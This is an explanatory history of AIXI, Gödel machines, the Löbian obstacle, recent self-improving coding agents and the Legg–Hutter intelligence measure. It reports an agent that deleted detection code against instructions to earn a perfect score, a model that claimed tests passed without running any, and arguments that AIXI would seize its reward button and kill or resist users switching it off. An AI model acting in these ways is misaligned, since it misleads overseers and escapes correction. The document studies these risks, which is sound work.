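4. Apply the principle to the statement 0 = 1. It then says that if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to saying that F never proves 0 = 1, and so that F is consistent.
5. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. F therefore cannot prove the principle, and the argument fails at step 2.

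A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 strengthens the result and gives the obstacle its name. It shows that F can prove "if F proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that F already proves. The agent can accept any particular proof once it has checked it, but it cannot commit in advance to accepting whatever its successor will prove, which it would have to do before handing over control.

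Adding the principle to F as an axiom fails because the successor would use the enlarged system too, so the axiom would have to cover that system as well. A system with such an axiom about itself proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that a terrible action is the best one. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

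An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle prevents the paradox here, and any way of removing the obstacle must avoid bringing back the paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the same problem arises when a Gödel machine switches to another Gödel machine and when it speeds up its own proof search. A machine cannot prove that the proofs of another Gödel machine with the same axioms will be trustworthy. This also casts doubt on Schmidhuber's example of the faster subroutine if the subroutine belongs to the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner helps only if they lead to good rewrites, and the machine cannot prove that they will.

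The other difficulty is that the current machine cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than leaving its software unchanged and continuing to search, because it cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, further searching could produce a "proof" in favour of any program, and by luck that program might be the best possible one.

This is consistent with the global optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that pass the check, but it suggests that few interesting rewrites would pass. Schmidhuber's lever example should still work, because the new program no longer searches for proofs and no alternative can earn more than the maximum reward. But a machine that can only simplify itself is far from the open-ended self-improver he had in mind.

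### Ways around the obstacle and their costs

The simplest workaround uses a sequence of formal systems. The first, F₀, is ZFC. F₁ adds to F₀ the principle that whatever F₀ proves is true, F₂ adds the same principle about F₁, and so on. An agent that uses F₇ can trust a successor that uses F₆. But each rewrite moves one system down, so after seven rewrites the agent reaches F₀ and can't justify another. Starting with a higher system allows more rewrites, but still a finite number, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor.

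Fallenstein found a sequence that runs the other way, in which each system trusts the next one up and the rewrites can go on indefinitely. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, a certain checkable condition holds". "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition. A promise to press a button at some unspecified time does not have this form, so the agent cannot use it to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total discounted rewards can take the required form if the rewards and discounts are computable rational numbers. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

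Another approach replaces certainty with probability. Christiano and others tried this in 2013 with a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, but Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox arises in their system in almost the same form. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not prove that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results hold only under certain conditions and concern versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

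It is unclear how much the obstacle matters for real systems. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they argue that a self-improving AI would probably still use it to check its successor's source code when it needed very high confidence. The self-improving systems built since then do not attempt such proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

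In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works, but the model never changes.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. A child with a lower score than its parent can stay, because it may lead to something better. The lineage of the best agent on one benchmark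 included two such children.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench (problems from real open-source projects) and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). Among other things, the agents had learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used during the run. With it, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

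Two comparisons suggest that it matters both that improved agents make the edits and that the system keeps earlier versions. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the edits, and a bad edit made later improvements harder when the system kept only the latest version. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the system the first practical Gödel machine built on a foundation model. Unlike the original, the system has no axioms and proves nothing, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle but cannot guarantee that an edit is an improvement. A benchmark score replaces the utility function. The procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive is fixed, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite its own search.

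Zhang and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which the score was a poor measure of the goal. They asked the system to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result without using the tool. In one case, the model wrote that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers' code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

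One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault itself. A system that chose purely by score would have selected the first agent. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and such cheating was more frequent when they did not hide it.

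### The Huxley–Gödel Machine and later systems

Schmidhuber, by then at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, returned to the subject in October 2025 as a co-author of *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) questioned the assumption that the agents that code best are also best at producing better descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the Darwin machine's guidance and the later success of an agent's descendants was only 0.29.

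The Huxley–Gödel Machine scores an agent by pooling the test results of its clade, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 3 tests out of 10, and its two children pass 7 and 8 out of 10. The clade has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. Agent B passes 5 out of 10 and its only child 4, so its clade has passed 45%. The Darwin machine's scoring would favour B, but the Huxley–Gödel Machine is more likely to choose A as the next parent. The clade-based estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the later success of descendants.

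Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true long-term value of every clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. Schmidhuber's machine has only one lifetime, and every step of its search uses up part of it, so the theorem applies to a much easier problem. The real system also has only estimates of the clades' values.

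Both systems started at 40% on the 60 tasks. The Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 56.7% with 517 hours of processor time, and the Darwin machine reached 53.3%, two tasks fewer, with 1,231 hours. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley–Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

In August 2026, a successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), changed the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. The earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The new one can also show it another agent's attempt at the same task, or several of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps separate a recurring weakness from a chance failure.

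With the same number of tests and edits, the Mendel machine improved an agent from 50.8% to 93.2% on a subset of Polyglot, while the Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel machine reached 78.3% and the Huxley–Gödel Machine 73.3%. The starting agent already solved 68.3% of these tasks, far more than the starting agents of 2025 did, so better language models explain much of the rise in absolute scores.

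Another 2026 system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. This restores some of the self-reference in Schmidhuber's design but does not require a proof. Liu and colleagues warn that a mistaken or malicious edit can persist in an agent's descendants, and they ran their own agents in isolated containers without network access.

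## Exchanges between the Lugano researchers and the Singularity Institute (2002 to 2012)

The Singularity Institute's work on the Löbian obstacle followed a decade of informal argument about AIXI and the Gödel machine. Much of it took place on public mailing lists, whose archives show who wrote what. Other conversations were in person, and the only evidence of them is people's memories.

### Wei Dai's reply to Hutter

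On 24 April 2002, Hutter introduced his first AIXI report to the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and said he would welcome discussion of it there. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who had started the list, replied the next day.

Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, pointed out that the agent in Hutter's model only maximises a sum of numbers. Its intended goal has to be encoded in the part of the environment that judges its decisions and sends the rewards. Dai asked how this evaluator could be intelligent enough for the job. If it is less intelligent than the agent, the agent can find its weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. For example, if a camera checks whether a room is clean, a capable agent may learn to hold a picture of a clean room in front of the lens. Dai thought that simply assuming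 an evaluator as intelligent as the agent only moved the problem elsewhere.

He suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and defining the agent's objectives in terms of the environment's internal state rather than the information it receives. People care about things they will never perceive, such as what happens after they die, and a theory in which goals concern only perceptions cannot explain this.

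Dai expected this to be very difficult. A universal agent's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and there was very little theory about their internal states. One program might track atoms, and another might use an encoding in which nothing corresponds to a room. AIXI avoids the difficulty because it uses only each program's predicted observations and rewards. Dai recalled years later that Hutter had not replied to his message.

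### AIXItl against its own copy

AIXI also came up on the AGI mailing list. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who was developing a system called Novamente, was a leading participant. In November 2002 he told the list that Hutter had reduced general intelligence to a problem of saving time and memory, at least for anyone who defines intelligence as maximising some function of a system's behaviour. He found the work more exciting in theory than in practice. Hutter links to the discussion from the web page of his December 2000 report. His selection from it, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, includes Goertzel's explanation and another participant's opinion that the theory was "great stuff, just subtly misleading in certain respects".

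In 2003, Yudkowsky used AIXI on the list to try to persuade Goertzel that nobody should build a superhuman AI without a systematic theory of how to make it moral. Goertzel was unsure whether such a theory was necessary, or possible with existing knowledge, and expected to learn more by experimenting with working systems. Yudkowsky replied that the experiments might give no warning, because an AI could seem to learn good behaviour while it was weak and then wipe out humanity once it was strong enough.

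He complained that whenever he found a flaw in an informal design, its author could appeal to some feature not yet described. AIXI was completely defined, so nobody could defend it that way. He asked Goertzel to agree that if Goertzel's plan for teaching an AI morality would lead to disaster when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had failed to notice, Goertzel was not ready to create an AI more intelligent than people. Goertzel answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and that what he spotted in a few spare moments was poor evidence of what his team would spot in Novamente. A flaw in AIXI counts against another design only if that design shares it, but overlooking the flaw would still have been a bad sign.

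Yudkowsky also questioned AIXItl's competence, as distinct from its morals. He promised a fair, physically possible challenge that ordinary reasoning could solve and AIXItl could not, with success measured purely by reward. At least one participant did not believe such a challenge existed.

Legg, who became a doctoral student in Lugano that year, tried to guess what it was. He suggested giving the agent mathematical statements, some of them like Gödel's unprovable ones, and rewarding it for each one it correctly judged true or false. He suspected this was too close to the ideas of Roger Penrose, the physicist who argued that human mathematicians can see truths no machine can reach. Yudkowsky said he had something quite different in mind, and that he expected AIXItl to do far better than people at Legg's task. After a penalty for a wrong answer, it would look for whatever rule predicted the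 trainer's rewards, and would not have to stay within one formal system.

The challenge was a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player faces an exact copy of itself. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With typical rewards, the first player earns the following:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

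A person who knows that the opponent is an exact copy in an identical situation can reason that both will make the same choice. The only possible results are then 3 for each or 1 for each, so cooperating is better.

According to Yudkowsky, AIXItl has no such insight because its definition gives it no way of recognising that the other player is running the same program. It treats the copy as a part of the environment whose move it has to predict. If it assigns probability p to the copy cooperating, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is, so both copies defect and earn 1. AIXItl also cannot find out what its copy will do by simulating it, because in each cycle the copy computes for up to about 2^l times as long as any program AIXItl is allowed to consider.

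The argument works best for a game played once. If two copies play many rounds and always receive the same inputs, they always make the same move, so to each copy the environment appears to give a reward of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A very short program describes this, so a universal learner that has tried both moves should learn that cooperating gives the higher reward, without learning why.

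The Prisoner's Dilemma example does not contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl either. The theorem compares programs in the same situation, but in the example the person plays against another person and AIXItl plays against another AIXItl. Many decision theorists would also deny that defecting is a mistake, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. In a later online discussion, a critic objected that for every game that favours some feature of an agent, another game makes that feature look bad. Another participant replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma was hardly an obscure choice.

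Yudkowsky's criticism was an early version of a problem that researchers later studied in detail in work on embedded agents, which are agents whose hardware and code are part of their environment. Hutter eventually studied it too. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI does fail as an embedded agent in the ways commonly claimed.

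### Yudkowsky and Dai on the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine does have a description of its own code, so it might seem to be what Yudkowsky was asking for. He and Dai discussed it in October 2004. Yudkowsky had suggested that the design might work if the machine handled changes to its theorem verifier separately from other changes. Dai thought this unnecessary because the designer could choose axioms that would let the machine replace its verifier only after proving that the new one accepted exactly the same proofs, but faster.

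Eight years before the workshop on tiling agents, Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, wanted to know which axioms would do this. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the right answer. Chess programs, for example, use alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the result and provably chooses as well as a full search. But a useful shortcut may work only some of the time, and he knew of no formal system for proving that such a shortcut raises expected utility. He thought Gödel's results would probably complicate matters further when the shortcut was a change to the theorem prover itself.

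Dai also argued that the axioms might contain mistakes that the AI could not correct, such as a careless utility function, and he did not see how anyone could define a safe one for a general AI. He thought that the Gödel machine had inherited this problem from AIXI and that Schmidhuber did not seem to address it. Yudkowsky called it "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell", using his term for AI that is reliably good for people. But he thought it unfair to single out Schmidhuber for a problem that most of the field ignored, "unless he's planning to actually build a Godel Machine".

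### Who first said that AIXI would seize its rewards

The argument that AIXI would take control of its rewards is separate from the argument about copies. An agent can defect against its copy without tampering with its rewards, and an agent that plays every game perfectly may still prefer to control whoever gives out the rewards.

Readers have often credited the argument about rewards to Yudkowsky. In a wiki entry on the delusion box, AlexMennen (2013) says Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau did that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry refers to a message on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded, and the message's web address suggests it was sent in January 2005.

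Yudkowsky had made related claims earlier. In his 2003 exchange with Goertzel, he offered to show that a plan for moral training could end in human extinction if applied to AIXI, but he did not set out the steps there. On 29 May 2003, he objected more specifically to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to reward an AI for human happiness. He wrote that vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions would satisfy such an AI just as well as people, and that the AI would seem to work until it was able to replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers this objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

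The table below sets these statements beside the passage in Hutter's book about agents that manipulate people or hack their rewards.

| Date | Writer | Claim | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2002 | Dai | An agent like AIXI will exploit a less intelligent evaluator | Archived message |
| 17 January 2003, unconfirmed | Hutter | Agents may manipulate their teachers or hack their rewards | Title page of a chapter revised later |
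| 29 May 2003 | Yudkowsky | An AI rewarded for happy faces will replace people when it can | Quotation in Hibbard |
| January 2005 | Yudkowsky | AIXI will control its reward channel | Web address cited by AlexMennen |
| 2005 | Hutter | Same passage as above | Published book |

Dai's message is therefore the earliest dated statement of the argument about AIXI, almost nine months before the earliest possible date for Hutter's passage. The order of Hutter's and Yudkowsky's statements is less clear. If the January 2003 report already contained Hutter's passage, it came before Yudkowsky's message of 29 May. If Hutter added it for the book, Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard came first, although it was not about AIXI.

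The messages establish that someone outside Lugano put the problem to Hutter in public before the earliest known date of his own discussion of it. The dates do not show that Hutter got the idea from Dai. Both mention drugs, but Dai's example is the people who abuse them, while Hutter's is the majority who do not. The comparison is also obvious.

Years later, even Dai had trouble remembering who had said what. He thought he had seen Yudkowsky give a talk about AIXI getting rid of all the humans and putting a brick on its reward button, but the speaker was someone known online as Roko. After more searching, Dai found that he had made a version of the argument himself.

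### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on learning from reward

By 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky was answering Hibbard's criticisms, including the charge that the Singularity Institute neglected the political process needed to make AI safe (Yudkowsky 2003). The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI as a global risk. The draft quoted a 2001 paper in which Hibbard proposed building a superintelligence to recognize happy human faces, voices and body language, with that recognition as its source of reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

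Hibbard objected that he had since changed his proposal so that the AI would keep learning from people what happiness is. He also thought the example absurd, because a system intelligent enough to take over the world could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that telling two things apart is easy, but classifying them as people would is difficult. He illustrated this with a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to recognise cloudy days because the photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy weather. A far larger network would have made the same mistake with the same photographs, since sorting them by weather and sorting them by tanks gave identical results.

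Similarly, suppose the training data contain three smiling people as positive examples and dogs, cats, cars and boats as negative ones. The rule "smiling people" fits the data, but so does "anything with the shape of a smile". The two rules agree until the AI encounters smiley faces or becomes able to manufacture them. More intelligence does not help, because the new pictures don't show which rule the trainers meant. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's revised proposal had the same fault, since tiny loudspeakers chirping approval could replace people who agreed with the AI.

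Hibbard (2006) replied that people learn to classify things similarly enough to understand each other. If an AI is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications and is sufficiently intelligent, it will learn to classify as they do. People agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a person.

This is a good answer to the story about tanks, since an AI that keeps asking people about new cases can correct a rule that happened to fit the old ones. It is a weaker answer to the loudspeakers, because an AI whose reward depends on the sound may produce recordings even if it knows they are not real agreement. Dai's argument concerns this second kind of failure, which does not require the agent to misunderstand anything.

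Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky was attacking a particular kind of neural network, whereas reinforcement learning is a general framework that many algorithms can implement, including undiscovered ones. He counted evolution and the scientific method as examples. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, he named Legg and Hutter among the respected researchers who used the framework.

Yudkowsky complained in 2003 that Hibbard and others defended their designs by appealing to unspecified algorithms. This defence is harder to make with AIXI, a reinforcement learner whose ability to learn and plan is limited only by its data. If AIXI would still exploit a badly chosen reward, a better algorithm cannot fix the problem.

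Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far an AI's friendliness could be assured. Hibbard had added safeguards to his proposal, such as treating dead people as maximally unhappy so that the AI would have no reason to kill unhappy ones. Yudkowsky compared such refinements to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought that making this more likely was "about as good as it gets". He later worked on utility functions that refer to an agent's model of its environment, an approach similar to one Dai had sketched in 2002.

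### Jobs, a prize and the Singularity Summits

Goertzel connected several of the people involved. Legg had worked at Goertzel's AI company, Webmind, before going to Lugano. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited *Artificial General Intelligence*, which contains the 2007 version of Hutter's long introduction to AIXI.

The Singularity Institute's Canadian arm awarded Legg a prize for his 2008 doctoral thesis, which discusses the dangers of superintelligent machines as well as their mathematics.

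The Institute also invited all three Lugano researchers to its Singularity Summits, public conferences on the future of AI. Schmidhuber and Hutter spoke in New York in 2009, and Legg spoke in San Francisco in 2010, when DeepMind's founders were looking for their first investors. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had a chance to present their arguments to the researchers in person at these meetings, but no transcript of the private conversations is known.

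### What Hutter did or did not concede

In 2012, Yudkowsky published a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had criticised the Singularity Institute. In the reply, Yudkowsky praised Hutter as a rare AI researcher who had defined his design exactly enough to recognise its danger. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter had realised after some discussion with the Institute's staff that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

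A reader who knew Hutter a little doubted this and wrote to him. Hutter replied that he had never said it and that these were mainly open questions. His reply is consistent with a listener's account of his 2010 conference talk, in which he apparently said he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not take over its reward.

The reader had also asked Yudkowsky's associate Carl Shulman, who had written that the argument had convinced AIXI's originators. Shulman remembered overhearing part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit a few years earlier, in which Schmidhuber first resisted Yudkowsky's argument and later agreed. Because the conversation was with Schmidhuber, it does not support the claim about Hutter.

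Yudkowsky agreed that the correspondence could be published. He suggested that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions he had once accepted, but acknowledged that he might have misremembered. He strongly recalled that Hutter had responded to the concern by inventing a variant of AIXI, the "Azathoth Equation", which discounts future rewards extremely steeply. This variant would sit in its box pressing its own reward button and would leave people alone unless it expected a disturbance within about five seconds.

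Suppose the variant halves the value of a reward for every second of delay. Rewards after the first minute would then make up less than a billionth of a billionth of the total value, so the agent would sacrifice almost nothing now to stop someone from switching it off later. It would still fight an interruption it expected immediately, and it would take any precaution that didn't reduce its reward. The only evidence for Hutter's proposal is Yudkowsky's recollection. If Hutter did propose this variant, he must have taken the danger seriously enough to look for a remedy, but he may not have considered the danger proven for AIXI itself.

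Hutter's book supports only part of the claim. In it, he treats reward hacking by AIXI as possible but unlikely, and he does not say that AIXI would kill anyone. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a further argument. An agent that has taken over its reward button gains nothing more from its users, who might take the button back or switch the agent off. If the agent has a long future ahead and can remove them at little risk, doing so raises its expected reward. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Hutter record a public dialogue to create an accessible record of their views.

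## The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence (2005 to 2015)

The arguments about AIXI's behaviour assumed that it was extremely intelligent. Hutter had ranked agents by their expected reward under the universal prior, and he and Legg developed this ranking into a numerical measure that they could defend as a definition of intelligence for any machine. They published a two-page sketch in 2005, which *New Scientist* covered that August. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the full argument, which starts with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and ends with a formula.

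### From a collection of definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). They based their own on ten that seemed to take a similar view. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed the first modern intelligence test, considered judgement the essential faculty, which included adapting to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn emphasised learning from experience. Robert Sternberg described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life.

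These definitions all describe an individual who interacts with an external world, can succeed or fail at some goal, and has to learn because the situation may be new. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence does not mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought, which 52 experts had listed in a joint statement on the subject. They regarded these abilities as means to success. An agent that lacked them would do worse in many environments, so a definition based on results already takes them into account. They also left out efficiency, which several AI researchers had included in their definitions. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems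 as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent.

Existing tests did not suit Legg and Hutter's purpose. An IQ score compares a person with a population, and there is no stable population of machines. In the Turing test, a machine passes if judges who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. A machine can therefore do better by imitating human weaknesses, such as typing errors and slow arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge mistook a human participant for a machine, explaining that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

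### The formula

The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The intelligence of agent π (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |
| E | All computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1 |
| μ | One of these environments |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of its shortest description in bits |
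| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to earn in μ |

The formula specifies goals through rewards. A tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog or an arbitrary machine, but can reward it for doing the right thing. The agent then has to discover what earns the reward.

The limit on total reward replaces AIXI's lifespan m, which somebody had to choose. Legg and Hutter also considered discounting later rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle. At 5% per cycle, an agent hardly looks more than 20 cycles ahead, and for any percentage, some task requires looking further ahead. They therefore let each environment determine when it gives rewards, as long as the total stays within 1.

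For example, suppose a ball appears at random in one of three places each round, and the agent earns 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on for pressing the matching button. An agent that always presses the matching button earns 1 in total, while one that always presses the first button can expect 1/3. The first ten rounds account for 99.9% of the available reward, so an agent that needs longer than that to learn the game gains almost nothing by learning it.

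As with Solomonoff's hypotheses, the environments cannot all have equal weight. Weighting them by simplicity rewards agents that prefer simple explanations, which Legg and Hutter considered part of intelligence even when it leads to disaster. They imagine a game with twenty $10 notes on a table. A player who answers "yes" receives the next note, and one who answers "no" loses it. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have noticed the pattern and will say "yes" again, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in round 13. A player who has missed the pattern may say "no" and survive. The measure averages over many environments, so an occasional lucky mistake counts for little.

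A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. If an environment behaves in an extremely complicated way but always gives the maximum reward, every agent does equally well in it. The weights depend only on the length of each environment's description, so they do not measure difficulty.

AIXI has the highest score because Υ is the same weighted average of rewards that AIXI maximises, but it is not the best agent in every environment. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would beat it in their first games of chess because AIXI would still have to learn the rules.

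Deep Blue's score is very low, since chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a simple learner that records the average reward for each action after each observation, usually picks the action with the highest average and occasionally tries another at random. They ranked an agent that remembers more of its history above the simple learner, and one that also plans two steps ahead higher again. They did not know where to place humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

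### Two policies in three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Policy A does best in the simplest environment and policy B in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.294. B's is 0.5/4 + 0.9/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.269. A is more intelligent by this measure, although B earns more in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average.

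Complexity depends on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. On another machine, the shortest description of the first environment might take 5 bits and that of the third only 2, which would swap their weights. A's score would fall to about 0.141 and B's would rise to about 0.378, so B would now rank as more intelligent even though neither policy had changed.

This is compatible with the theorem that changing machines alters complexity by at most a constant. Here the constant is 3 bits, which can multiply or divide a weight by up to 8. In prediction, this factor matters less as data rule out wrong programs, but the measure has no data to correct its weights.

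### Hibbard's biased machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different universal machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that without some restriction on the machine, the bias can be extreme. For any environment, there is a universal machine on which that environment determines almost the entire score.

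A reference machine can be designed so that the one-bit program "1" produces chess and every other working program begins with ten zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than one thousandth. An agent's score is half its expected reward at chess, plus a negligible amount. On this machine, Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent agents possible, far above the simple learner that Legg and Hutter ranked ahead of it.

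A useful measure of intelligence has to be biased towards some environments. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, because the past contains no information about the future and learning is useless. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) developed this result further. The difficulty is justifying which environments to favour. Hibbard suggested basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

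### Bad priors for AIXI

Measuring AIXI's intelligence requires choosing a universal Turing machine twice, once for the prior that AIXI plans with and once for the weights in the measure. AIXI is certain to score highest only if the two machines are the same. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out what can happen if they differ. Jan Leike was Hutter's doctoral student, so the most damaging results about AIXI came from Hutter's own group.

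AIXI can be made to score badly by changing the universal machine that defines the measure, without changing AIXI itself. In one version of Hutter's heaven-and-hell environment, the first action AIXI takes leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. Some universal machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, however foolish it is.

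The other way is to keep the measure and change AIXI's prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can define a threatening environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but sends it to hell as soon as it deviates. If the prior gives this environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments, AIXI has only one chance in 101 of escaping hell when it deviates, so it can expect a reward of less than 0.01. It will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

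Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. While AIXI obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 and AIXI never discovers that the threat is empty. Like the agent that never opens a door, it gets no data about what it avoids. If the policy it obeys is bad enough, its score falls close to the lowest any agent can get.

For agents with a finite lifetime, another machine makes every action look equally good. Each of its programs begins with a string of bits, one for each cycle of the agent's life, and each bit determines whether the machine reverses the agent's action in that cycle. When the results are averaged over all possible strings, the agent's choices make no difference.

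That last machine is plainly artificial, because it has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime. The dogmatic one is harder to exclude. Requiring that each machine can imitate the other with little extra code can fail to exclude it. With the odds used above, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary program. An ordinary machine imitating the dogmatic one has to describe the policy, but that description is short if the policy is to do nothing. Markus Müller had tried to identify the most natural universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution.

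Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI in 2002, does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Any policy and a supposedly better rival must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it is not at least as good in every environment. The environment is computable even if the policy is not, because it only has to store one finite history and one action.

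In 2007, Legg and Hutter cited a theorem that AIXI becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent can. But with a dogmatic prior, AIXI may keep playing a poor slot machine forever, as long as the machine pays something. Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". They still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a chosen universal Turing machine.

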